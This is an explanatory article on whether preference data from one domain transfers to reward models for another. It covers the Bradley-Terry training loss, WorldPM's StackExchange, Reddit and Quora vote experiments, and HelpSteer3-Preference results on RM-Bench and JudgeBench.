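# Does preference data from one domain transfer to reward models for another?

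## Reward models, preference data and what transfer means

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judgement because training a language model takes far more judgements than people could supply. They first collect comparisons, in which a person or another language model marks the better of two answers to the same prompt. They then train the reward model so that its scores agree with those comparisons as often as possible, and use it to score answers that nobody has judged.

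The best-known use of reward models is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to write high-scoring answers more often. Best-of-N selection is simpler. It draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists filtering training data as a use.

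Developers can do without a reward model in some fields, where a program can run the code or check the final number, but they still use reward models for everything else. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model after its pretraining, uses a learned reward model only at the last stage, for open-ended quality "where no deterministic verifier exists". Much of medical advice, counselling and creative writing fits that description, and preference comparisons are also hard to collect in these fields.

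### From comparisons to a score

The unit of training data is the preference pair: a prompt x with two answers, one marked as preferred (chosen) and the other as not (rejected). To get from such pairs to a score, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred:

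P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here r(x, A) is the score of answer A to prompt x. Suppose A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B is about 69%. If the scores are equal, the predicted chance is 50%.

Training searches for scores that make the recorded preferences probable. For n pairs with chosen answers y⁺ and rejected answers y⁻, the loss to be minimised is

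L = −(1/n) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

If the labeller in the example chose A, the pair adds −log 0.69, or about 0.37, to the sum. If the labeller chose B, the pair adds −log 0.31, or about 1.17, and training pushes the scores towards the opposite order.

This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to both scores does not change it, so the scale has no fixed zero, and raw scores from different domains are not comparable. *Rufus-Air* reports that one open reward model gave an average score of −4.23 to the chosen answers in HH-RLHF, an early collection of comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, and 12.08 to the *rejected* answers in a collection of votes by chatbot users. The paper warns against ranking the datasets by such numbers.

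A preference pair also records which answer was chosen but not why. A reward model can therefore lower its loss by learning any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers, whether that is factual accuracy or a style feature such as length.

### Scalar and generative reward models

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, describe the standard construction. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and a small added layer (a "linear head") computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. Training on preference pairs sets the head's weights and usually adjusts the underlying language model as well. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model learned about medicine or Python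 in pretraining, which is one reason to hope for transfer.

The result is a scalar reward model, which outputs only a number. A generative reward model writes a critique before giving a score or verdict. In the version that *RRC* (2026) describes, the model receives an instruction, the prompt and both answers, and outputs its preference as text. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) also lists a hybrid, with one output for the number and another for the critique. The same preference pairs can be used to train scalar or generative models.

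Two variants of the reward model appear in experiments on transfer. A process reward model, used mostly in mathematics, scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. An implicit reward model scores an answer y to a prompt x as β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)), where β is a fixed constant, and has no added layer. The score measures how much more probable y is under the trained language model π than under the starting model π₀. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model directly on preference pairs, produces an implicit reward model as a by-product.

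### Why developers look outside the domain

Comparisons for general chat are plentiful and fairly cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large open collection of preference pairs, reports that each pair takes between 10 seconds and 5 minutes of labour and costs $0.10 to $0.70. Specialist comparisons are scarcer and more expensive. For a medical test set in *ProMedical*, Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had licensed physicians check two answers against a detailed list of criteria. The physicians spent about half an hour on each pair and were paid $4 for it.

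That works out to $8 an hour, and other projects pay far more. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a study of medical triage advice, paid US physicians $200 an hour and physicians elsewhere $125. At the US rate, a half-hour comparison costs $100, so 10,000 comparisons, a modest number for training, would cost $1 million. The same number of ordinary comparisons would cost $1,000 to $7,000.

Cheaper labellers cannot always replace experts. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that some pairs were hard for annotators to judge without domain knowledge. Language models can do some of the work. Geng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to label their training data, and its labels matched the experts' in 93.2% of cases, though physicians had first helped to refine the criteria it applied. Still, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept hiring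 human specialists to label data even though they had access to the strongest language models. A developer with a few hundred expert pairs, or none, has good reason to try the hundreds of thousands of pairs that already exist for other domains.

### What a domain is made of

In preference data, a domain covers more than a topic such as law or cooking. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) treat each dataset as its own domain, with its own prompts, response styles, annotation protocol and artifacts, even when two datasets are both meant to measure helpfulness. It helps to split a domain into four components: the prompts, the people or models who wrote the answers, the people or models who labelled them, and the criteria the labellers applied.

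Preference data can come from very different domains. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) made preference pairs from votes on StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. HelpSteer3-Preference includes a code subset, and ProMedical provides a medical training set.

| | StackExchange votes | HelpSteer3-Preference, code | ProMedical training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Questions posted on the forums | Coding requests that users had made to ChatGPT and shared | Medical questions |
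| Writers of the answers | Forum users | 17 language models | Three language models |
| Labellers | Forum users who vote | People with work experience in software engineering | GPT-4.1 |
| Criteria | Whatever earns votes | General guidelines, plus readable comments and established coding style | Safety first, then clinical quality, then extras such as empathy |

A developer who moves from the first column to the third changes all four components at once. If the reward model then does badly, the drop in accuracy alone does not show which change caused it. The change of topic may matter least. A reward model trained on forum answers has learned from text that people wrote in a hurry, and its training data may not include any of the long, tidy answers with headings that a current language model writes.

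### Shift in texts and shift in criteria

Of these four components, prompts and answers are the texts being judged, while labellers and criteria determine the judgement. A change in prompts or answers is a shift in texts. The reward model has to score unfamiliar topics or writing, but a given pair of answers would be judged the same way as before. A change in labellers or criteria is a shift in criteria, where the same two answers to the same prompt would be judged differently.

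Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) set up a fairly clean case of the first kind in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. The training pairs are summaries of Reddit posts, and the test pairs are summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labellers judged both, though they may have wanted slightly different things from a news summary, so the criteria are only roughly constant. Lin and colleagues call this a prompt shift, as distinct from a response shift, in which the prompts stay the same and a different model writes the answers.

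Response shift arises even when a developer stays within one domain. The textbook-style treatment *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that labellers judge answers from one distribution, but training changes the policy, which then produces answers from another. The new answers may have lengths, formats or loopholes that were rare in the preference data, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

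Geng and colleagues illustrate a shift in criteria with two answers about a prenatal screening test. The user's wife lost an earlier pregnancy to a structural defect of the foetus, and the user wants to know whether the new result is good or bad. Both answers read the numbers correctly. One explains that this blood test cannot rule out the earlier defect and names the later scan that looks for it. The other is warmer, but claims "15+ years" of experience in reviewing such reports, which no language model has. Under the ProMedical criteria, a safety violation decides the comparison before anything else counts, so the second answer loses. Geng and colleagues suspect that general labellers might have chosen it for its confident tone. This conjecture is plausible, and if it is right, general chat data would contain the opposite label for this pair.

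The two shifts have different remedies. If only the texts change, a reward model that had fully learned the source criteria would also be right in the target domain, and more source data, or more varied source data, could bring a model closer to that. If the criteria change, source data alone can raise accuracy only so far. For example, if the two sets of labellers would disagree on 15% of the target pairs, a reward model that reproduces the source labellers' choices perfectly will be 85% accurate in the target domain, and improving on that requires information about the target criteria.

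Real domain shifts tend to change both the text being judged and the criteria for judging it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, define the gap between source and target as one of "style, topic, or implicit preference criteria". They count the shift between two Reddit forums, AskEngineers and AskCulinary, as near because the question-and-answer format stays the same. But people who vote on engineering advice may reward different kinds of evidence from people who vote on recipes.

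### Three ways to use outside data

The source domain is where the preference pairs come from, and the target domain is where the reward model will be used. Developers combine the two in three ways.

Zero-shot transfer means using a reward model in a target domain without training it on any preference pairs from that domain. Le and colleagues apply a strict version in which target examples may not be used to train the model, generate labels or tune the scoring layer. This is the cleanest test of what a model learns from source data alone, and it may be the only option for a developer without any expert labels.

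Joint training trains a single model on a mixture of preference pairs from several domains. The developer has to decide how much weight each source gets, and a few thousand expert pairs can easily have little effect among a million chat pairs. *RM-OPD* (2026) discusses joint training for generative reward models under the name mixed-domain reinforcement learning. It proposes instead training a specialist for each domain, then merging their abilities into one model.

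The third way is to train first on a large general collection and then on a small specialist one. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) introduced this as "preference model pre-training" in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, hoping that the second stage would need fewer human comparisons. *WorldPM* scales the first stage up to about 15 million forum pairs, then fine-tunes on sets of 7,000 to 800,000 human preferences. Because the specialist data comes last, it can correct criteria the model learned from the general data that are wrong for the specialist purpose.

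Each use needs its own baseline. A zero-shot result can be compared with guessing and, if target data exists, with a model trained on it. The baseline for a mixture or a sequence is the same model trained on the target pairs alone. If the model scores lower in the target domain with the outside data than without it, the result is negative transfer, even if the score is still far above chance.

### Pairwise accuracy and benchmarks

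The usual measure of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out preference pairs in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half a success. Guessing gives 50%. The measure ignores the size of the gap, so 1.2 against 0.4 counts as much as 0.41 against 0.40. One advantage is that accuracy, unlike raw scores, is comparable across domains.

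The highest achievable accuracy on a preference test set is often below 100% because people disagree about which response is better. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the ceiling for some older test sets at between 60 and 70% for this reason. An accuracy of 65% may therefore be close to the best possible on one dataset but poor on another.

A reward-model benchmark is a fixed set of test pairs that anyone can use to evaluate a reward model. RewardBench, the first widely used one, has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four main sections: chat, hard chat (trick questions and subtly wrong answers), safety, and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code. Its makers looked for pairs with a checkable reason for the verdict, such as a bug in the rejected program, which keeps disagreement between labellers low. In most of the six domains of its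 successor, RewardBench 2, the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores only 25% there. Such benchmarks have flaws too, and top scores on the first RewardBench had passed 95% by 2025.

### Two expectations

There are respectable reasons to expect transfer to work, and equally respectable ones to expect it to fail.

The optimistic view is that preferences share general criteria across domains. In both cooking and law, a correct answer is better than a wrong one, and a relevant answer is better than one that strays from the question. If a reward model learns to recognise these qualities, the source of its examples should matter little. Wang and colleagues take this idea furthest in *WorldPM*, where they train on ever more forum votes with the aim of reaching "a unified representation of human preferences".

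The pessimistic view is that a reward model learns patterns specific to its training dataset. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) argue in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that training on preference pairs leads models to memorise such shortcuts, for example which language model wrote an answer. If one language model's answers won most comparisons in the source data, its phrasing predicts the label there, and held-out pairs from the same collection will show the same pattern. In a domain where that language model wrote nothing, or wrote badly, the shortcut is useless or misleading.

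The two views are compatible, since a reward model can learn both general criteria for correctness and a preference for a particular author's phrasing from the same pairs. But they imply different effects from adding more source data. Accuracy should rise in both the source and target domains if the model relies mostly on general criteria. If it relies mostly on preferences specific to the source, source accuracy can keep rising while target accuracy stalls or falls, and a developer who tests only on held-out source pairs will not notice.

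## Training on forum votes: StackExchange, Reddit and Quora

On StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, several people reply to the same question and unpaid readers vote the replies up or down. Two replies to a question can then form a preference pair, based on their votes. Such pairs are plentiful, but most voters were trying to fix a program or enjoy a thread rather than label training data.

In 2021, Askell and colleagues used forum votes to pre-train preference models. After fine-tuning on 500 or 5,000 human comparisons, models that had first learned to rank forum data did better than models that had not. The preference loss transferred poorly on its own, so Askell and colleagues had to add a language-modelling loss, which trains the network to keep predicting text while it learns to rank.

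That work showed that forum votes can reduce the number of human labels needed, but it provided little evidence about how a forum-trained reward model would do on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues point out that it used at most about 5,000 human pairs and tested on held-out pairs from the same distribution. They studied performance on unfamiliar data with WorldPM, a family of reward models from Alibaba's Qwen team.

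### From votes to preference pairs

Wang and colleagues score each StackExchange reply by subtracting downvotes from upvotes and adding one if the asker accepted it. They randomly draw two replies with different scores and mark the higher-scoring one as chosen. They exclude most questions because these have only one reply.

One pair from the physics board shows what a model can learn from votes. A user asked whether a non-rotating planet could have gravity. The chosen reply, with four votes, explains in a short paragraph that everything with mass has gravity. The rejected reply, with no votes, discusses tidal locking, Pluto's moon and a book by Isaac Asimov before answering the question. A preference for replies like the first would be useful in almost any domain.

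Votes also reflect how early a reply was posted, not only its quality, because earlier replies have longer to collect them. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 385,000 pairs from 18 Reddit forums, accounts for this by marking a comment as preferred when it was posted later than the other but has a higher score, as *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains. Wang and colleagues describe no such rule, so some of their pairs may reflect little more than which answer was posted first.

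Developers can also introduce shortcuts when they supplement vote data with other comparisons. *LLUMI* (2026) trains a policy to write supportive replies to posts in Reddit's mental-health communities. It ranks comments by votes, but it also pairs the two top human comments with a language model's replies, which it labels as rejected. A reward model could get all of those extra pairs right by recognising machine writing, which would not help it choose between two machine-written replies.

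Another concern is that a reply with two votes may be no better than a reply with one. Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with narrow and wide vote margins. Accuracy on RewardBench rises from 79.9% for margins of one or two votes to 85.2% for margins of 11 or more, while accuracy on RM-Bench, another set of test pairs, falls from 75.2% to 71.1%. They concluded that the margin makes no difference, and the two changes do roughly cancel in an average, but the margin seems to affect what the model learns.

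### The forum matters more than the topic

To choose a source, Wang and colleagues took 800,000 pairs from each forum and trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5 separately on each set. They tested the trained models zero-shot on several benchmarks. PPE has one part with votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots, and another where answers are either right or wrong. RMB uses labels from GPT-4 with human checks. RM-Bench covers chat, code, mathematics and safety. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with separate rows for models trained only on parts of StackExchange.

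| Training pairs | PPE, human votes | PPE, right or wrong | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| StackExchange, all boards | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
| Mathematics board only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Programming board only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| All other boards | 62.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 72.3 |

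Training on StackExchange votes gives better results than training on Reddit or Quora votes on every benchmark, with a lead of as much as 17 points over Reddit on RMB. Each forum supplied the same number of pairs, so the amount of data can't explain the difference.

In the mathematics board's row, a model trained only on mathematics questions does about as well on general chat preferences as one trained on all of StackExchange. The board shares the rest of the site's format, moderation and, roughly, its voting habits. Reddit and Quora cover a wide range of topics under different rules, and models trained on them do much worse. A change of community therefore seems to hurt transfer far more than a change of topic, which has little effect.

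Topic still has some effect. The models trained on the mathematics and programming boards gain about 2.5 points on RM-Bench, where mathematics and code make up two of the four sections, but lose one or two points on RMB and RewardBench. Some of what models learn from the mathematics board may also have little to do with votes. *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* builds pairs from the beginnings and continuations of web documents, without human labels, and 11 million tokens of mathematical web text were enough for steady gains on RewardBench.

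Wang and colleagues conclude that human preferences are "domain-agnostic". Their test sets don't support so broad a claim, because none covers a field such as counselling, where the criteria for a good answer might differ from those on a technical forum. The safer conclusion is that voters on different boards of one well-moderated site reward similar qualities, and that these qualities also matter in general chat, code and mathematics.

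They also trained four models, one on each of the three forums and one on HelpSteer2, a set of comparisons by trained annotators, and tested each model on all four sources. Of the three forum models, the one trained on StackExchange again transferred best.

Quora's weakness seems to come from its labels. Wang and colleagues scored the Quora pairs with an existing reward model and removed every pair whose label conflicted with the scores. Accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.9% to 74.4%, higher than with unfiltered StackExchange data. The same filter added only one point for StackExchange, perhaps because its moderators had already removed many poor replies.

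Wang and colleagues nevertheless decided against filtering. They found that a model trained only on discarded pairs learned almost exactly the opposite preferences, with an accuracy of about 20% on RewardBench, and they argue that these votes are genuine preferences, not noise. But the result may simply reflect how the pairs were chosen. The filter discarded them because their labels contradicted a good reward model, so training on them teaches the opposite preferences whether or not the votes were genuine. Wang and colleagues are right, though, that filtering makes the new reward model inherit the filter's preferences along with its accuracy.

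### Fifteen million pairs

Wang and colleagues then collected every usable pair from StackExchange, about 15 million, and trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on each pair once. During training, they measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets unrelated to the forum. The results depend on the kind of test.

On adversarial tests, in which the rejected answer looks good but contains a planted error or strays from the question, all three models improved steadily with more forum data. The loss followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by about the same proportion. This result is relevant to the concern that reward models learn only surface features, because the tests are designed to detect this.

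On objective tests, where one answer is right and the other wrong, the results depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none of the six test sets. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on simple Python problems and on following exact instructions, but got worse on harder code and graduate-level science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. A likely reason is that votes can teach a model to prefer correct answers only if it can already sometimes identify them.

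More forum data did not help at any model size on the subjective tests, which were the Chatbot Arena votes, HelpSteer2 and GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness. The 72-billion-parameter model did no better on them than the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Why subjective tests did not improve

Wang and colleagues suspect that a forum-trained model scores lower because it gradually stops rewarding long answers with headings and lists, a style that many people and AI judges prefer. If so, the criteria for a good answer have shifted between the two domains, and more forum data cannot fix that.

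Several findings support them. When they controlled statistically for length and formatting, the 72-billion model moved ahead of the 7-billion model on the Chatbot Arena votes. They also used the models to select the best of 256 answers per prompt, and had AI judges rate the selected answers on two benchmarks. How long the 72-billion model kept improving depended on the judge's instructions. On Arena Hard, where the judge is told to value concise answers, its results improved until about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge is told only to pick the best answer from a human perspective, they peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

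Some Chatbot Arena labels are also plainly wrong. One user asked for a proof or disproof that if a divides b and c divides d, then a + c divides b + d. The user preferred an answer that claimed to prove the statement over one that disproved it with a counterexample: 2 divides 4 and 3 divides 9, but 5 does not divide 13. WorldPM scored the false proof at −1.84 and the counterexample at 0.76, which counts as a mistake on the test. Wang and colleagues picked this example to make their point, so it does not show how common such labels are.

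Style cannot be the whole explanation. HelpSteer2 is the best check, because its results hardly changed when Wang and colleagues controlled for style, yet more forum data brought no improvement there either. On the other two sets, controlling for style restored the benefit of a larger model, at least for the Arena votes, but not the benefit of more training. Wang and colleagues call this an open question.

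Part of the explanation could be that performance was measured by loss instead of accuracy. Suppose a model agrees with 65% of the labels in a noisy test set and always scores the two answers 0.8 apart. Its average loss is about 0.65. If further training widens every gap to 3 without changing which answers it prefers, the loss rises to 1.10, because each disagreement now adds more to the loss. A model can therefore look worse on subjective data just by becoming more confident. But the style analysis rescales the scores to fit each test set, which should remove most of this effect, and more data still did not bring an improvement. Forum voters and chatbot users therefore probably also differ somewhat in what they want.

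### How the preference for long answers fades

Forum voters slightly favour longer replies, perhaps because a long reply often reflects more effort. To track how this affected the models during training, Wang and colleagues split held-out forum pairs by whether the chosen answer was longer or shorter. Very early in training, accuracy was already 82% when the chosen answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. Accuracy on the longer-answer pairs then stayed about level. On the shorter-answer pairs, it rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of pairs seen, so each equal gain required multiplying the amount of data by the same factor.

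The 57% shows that even the early model used more than length, since a model that always picked the longer answer would get 0% on that group. But it leaned on length too heavily. To measure how heavily, Wang and colleagues use the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Here one variable records whether the model prefers the first answer of a pair, and the other whether the first answer is longer:

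φ = (n₁₁n₀₀ − n₁₀n₀₁) / √(n₁· n₀· n·₁ n·₀)

In this formula, n₁₁ is the number of pairs where both are true, n₀₀ the number where neither is, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ the numbers where only one is. The terms under the root are the totals for each value of each variable. If the longer answer comes first in half the pairs, a model that picks the longer answer 70% of the time, regardless of position, has a φ of 0.4. A model that ignores length has a φ of 0, and one that always picks the longer answer has a φ of 1.

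Suppose voters chose the longer answer in 60% of pairs, which gives the labels a φ of 0.2. With the early accuracies of 82% on those pairs and 57% on pairs where voters chose the shorter answer, the model would pick the longer answer in about 66% of all pairs. Its φ would be 0.33, a stronger preference for length than the voters had. If accuracy on the second group then rises to 70%, the model's φ falls to about 0.22, close to the voters' own. Wang and colleagues did find that the model's predictions correlated with length more strongly than the votes did, and that the correlation tended to decline with more data and larger models. The trend was similar but weaker for formatting marks such as headings and bold text.

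The change also appeared in machine-written text. In the best-of-256 experiment, the answers WorldPM selected became shorter as forum training continued, and the 72-billion-parameter model selected shorter answers than the 7-billion-parameter model. A reward model trained on a small sample of forum votes may therefore learn most of the length preference and little of the later correction.

### Forum votes before chat data

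Few developers would use forum votes alone if they had data closer to their target. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the forum-trained models on three other datasets and compared them with models fine-tuned without the forum training. The datasets were HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (100,000 pairs drawn from AI-labelled answers) and a set of 800,000 pairs from a project called RLHFlow.

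The reported gains are relative, so a rise from 60.75% to 69.30% on code appears as 14%. The table below gives the average change in percentage points for the 72-billion-parameter model, calculated from the reported style-controlled scores.

| Type of test | HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) | UltraFeedback (100,000) | RLHFlow (800,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8 tests) | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Subjective (3 tests) | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
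| Adversarial (3 tests) | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Safety (4 tests) | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Training on 15 million forum pairs first greatly improves results on the eight objective tests when the chat dataset has 7,000 pairs, but the benefit nearly disappears with 800,000. The 72-billion-parameter model averages 69.7% after training on HelpSteer2 alone (7,000 pairs) and 74.9% with the forum stage first. That is higher than its average with UltraFeedback alone (100,000 pairs, 72.2%) but lower than with RLHFlow alone (800,000 pairs, 78.1%).

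The three collections differ in content and labelling as well as size, so quantity alone does not explain the shrinking gain. The gain shrinks more slowly for the 7-billion model, from 2.6 points to 1.6. The small negative figures are hard to distinguish from chance, but they are a reason not to expect forum votes to improve safety judgements for a model that already has plenty of chat data. During forum training itself, Wang and colleagues saw the models become more wary of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

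Fine-tuning, the last training stage, can also undo what the model learned from forum votes, including skills the developer wants to keep. Before fine-tuning, WorldPM scored about 90% on RM-Bench's planted factual errors. After fine-tuning, the 72-billion-parameter model scored between 79% and 85%, close to models never trained on forum votes.

Most of the benefit came from the first 5 million forum pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried the whole sequence in Alibaba's own reinforcement learning, with a 32-billion-parameter policy and in-house preference data. Adding the forum stage raised the policy's score from 56.6 to 64.5 on the company's code benchmark and from 73.5 to 78.1 on creative writing, but only from 90.9 to 91.0 on Alpaca Eval.

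### Objections and outside tests

A year before WorldPM, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) were much less positive about forum data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained reward models on different datasets, cutting the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs each, and used each reward model to train the same 13-billion-parameter policy. The policy's average score on 11 benchmarks was 56.8 before this training and rose to 57.3 with StackExchange votes, 57.9 with Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 62.2 with UltraFeedback.

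The two results conflict less than they appear to, because Ivison and colleagues used votes as the only preference data, while WorldPM's best results come from using them as a first stage. Ivison and colleagues also used only 60,908 pairs, less than half a per cent of what WorldPM was eventually trained on, and WorldPM still relied heavily on length early in its training. For a developer who can use only one modest dataset, Ivison and colleagues' result is a good reason to choose chat comparisons.

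Wang and colleagues released the 72-billion-parameter model and its fine-tuned versions, so others could test them. In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the UltraFeedback version to train four policies and measured them on 20 benchmarks. All four policies scored higher on average with it than with any of four other conventional reward models, by 0.2 to 2.2 points over the runner-up. This is encouraging, but the other reward models had at most 27 billion parameters, so size alone might explain the lead.

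Dou and colleagues mainly studied their own method, POLAR, which pretrains a reward model without votes. They take two answers from one language model and a third from another, and train the reward model to identify which two came from the same model. They then fine-tune it on human rankings. A POLAR model with 7 billion parameters beat WorldPM with all four policies, by 2.1 to 6.7 points. The comparison was uneven, because POLAR compares each answer with a reference answer and WorldPM had none during this training. An ablation with one of the policies helps separate the effects of the reference and the pretraining. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with neither averaged 59.7, adding the reference raised this to 60.8, and adding the pretraining as well raised it to 63.2. So most of the gain came from the pretraining, which used no human judgements.

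*GRAM* (2025) likewise trains its reward model to generate unlabelled pairs of answers before training it on any preferences. These methods make it unclear how much of WorldPM's benefit comes from the votes. Its baseline skipped the forum stage, so it lacked both the votes and the extra training on millions of technical questions and answers. A fairer baseline would train on the same StackExchange text with a language-modelling loss and no votes, then go through the same fine-tuning.

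## One dataset divided by domain: HelpSteer3-Preference

The WorldPM experiments suggested that a change of community hurts transfer more than a change of topic, but StackExchange, Reddit and Quora differ in too many ways to isolate the cause. HelpSteer3-Preference allows a more controlled comparison. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA collected about 40,000 preference pairs in four parts: general, STEM, code, and multilingual. The answers in all four parts came from the same pool of language models, and the labellers followed largely the same guidelines. The team then trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as a reward model on different combinations of the parts.

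### Who labelled each part

| | General | STEM | Code | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 18,638 | 4,918 | 8,857 | 8,063 |
| Source of prompts | WildChat | WildChat | ShareGPT | ShareGPT |
| Labelling company | Scale AI | Scale AI | Scale AI | Translated |
| Required of labellers | Nothing special | Degree in a relevant subject | Work in software engineering | Fluency in the language |
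| Extra instructions | None | None | Check for comments and established coding style | Penalise answers in the wrong language |

WildChat and ShareGPT are collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT. The ShareGPT conversations end in April 2023, and the WildChat ones end a year later. The multilingual part of HelpSteer3-Preference covers 13 languages other than English, and Chinese accounts for 30% of it.

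Three to five people independently judged each pair, on a scale from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", and explained their judgement in a sentence or two. Wang and colleagues kept the three judgements that agreed best and averaged them, discarding the pair if even those three differed widely. They left ties out of the training data. Agreement between labellers is high in all four parts, partly because they discarded disagreements.

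The guidelines put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity, which includes readable formatting. Labellers were supposed to consider length only when two answers were otherwise tied, and then to slightly prefer the shorter one.

Under the guidelines, labellers of the general, STEM and multilingual parts also skipped any task that required writing or understanding non-trivial code, so those parts give a reward model practically no code comparisons to train on. All labellers skipped unsafe requests and requests for medical, legal or financial advice.

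### Two tests of correctness

Wang and colleagues tested their reward models on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In both, one answer is right and the other wrong.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether reward models detect small errors and whether style affects their scores. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, one reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66.

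RM-Bench has 529 mathematics questions, 441 on safety, 228 on code and 129 from general chat. GPT-4o wrote nearly all the answers, right and wrong, so a reward model can't do well just by recognising a stronger model's writing. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and kept one that passed an automatic check and one that failed. For chat, they had GPT-4o insert factual errors into good answers, and people checked the results.

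Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. Pairing three right versions with three wrong ones gives nine comparisons per question, which fall into three levels:

- Easy: the right answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one.
- Normal: both answers have the same style.
- Hard: the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted.

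A reward model that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy level and 0% on the hard level. The best model Liu and colleagues tested was 70.1% accurate overall but only 46.6% accurate on the hard level, which is worse than guessing.

For *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times each, using college-level exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming-contest problems. They kept the questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. This gave them 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The two answers in a pair are similar in style because the same model wrote both. Tan and colleagues tested five reward models, which scored between 59.4% and 64.3%.

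Neither benchmark measures whether a reward model can predict which of two correct answers people would prefer, and both are in English. Wang and colleagues therefore measured how well a reward model trained on each part of their dataset recognises correct English answers. They did not test a model trained on one part against the labels of another, which would have shown how far the four groups of labellers use the same criteria.

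### Results for each combination

The table gives the scalar reward models' accuracy in per cent. The pair counts are for the full parts, before ties and validation data were removed.

| Training data | Pairs | RM-Bench chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Hard level | RM-Bench overall | JudgeBench coding | JudgeBench overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 18,638 | 71.9 | 79.8 | 63.1 | 93.5 | 67.5 | 77.1 | 59.5 | 69.7 |
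| STEM only | 4,918 | 70.9 | 79.9 | 68.5 | 94.3 | 70.1 | 78.4 | 66.7 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 8,857 | 67.3 | 71.4 | 65.5 | 89.8 | 52.2 | 73.5 | 54.8 | 72.0 |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 86.2 | 82.4 | 66.8 | 94.1 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 59.5 | 69.4 |
| All but general | 21,838 | 74.0 | 74.1 | 66.2 | 94.5 | 64.9 | 77.2 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
| All but STEM | 35,558 | 72.5 | 75.8 | 66.6 | 93.4 | 66.1 | 77.1 | 61.9 | 70.3 |
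| All but code | 31,619 | 67.7 | 82.4 | 68.4 | 88.0 | 69.3 | 76.6 | 71.4 | 70.9 |
| All but multilingual ("English") | 32,413 | 75.4 | 84.5 | 69.3 | 90.4 | 71.1 | 79.9 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| Everything | 40,476 | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 71.9 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 68.9 |

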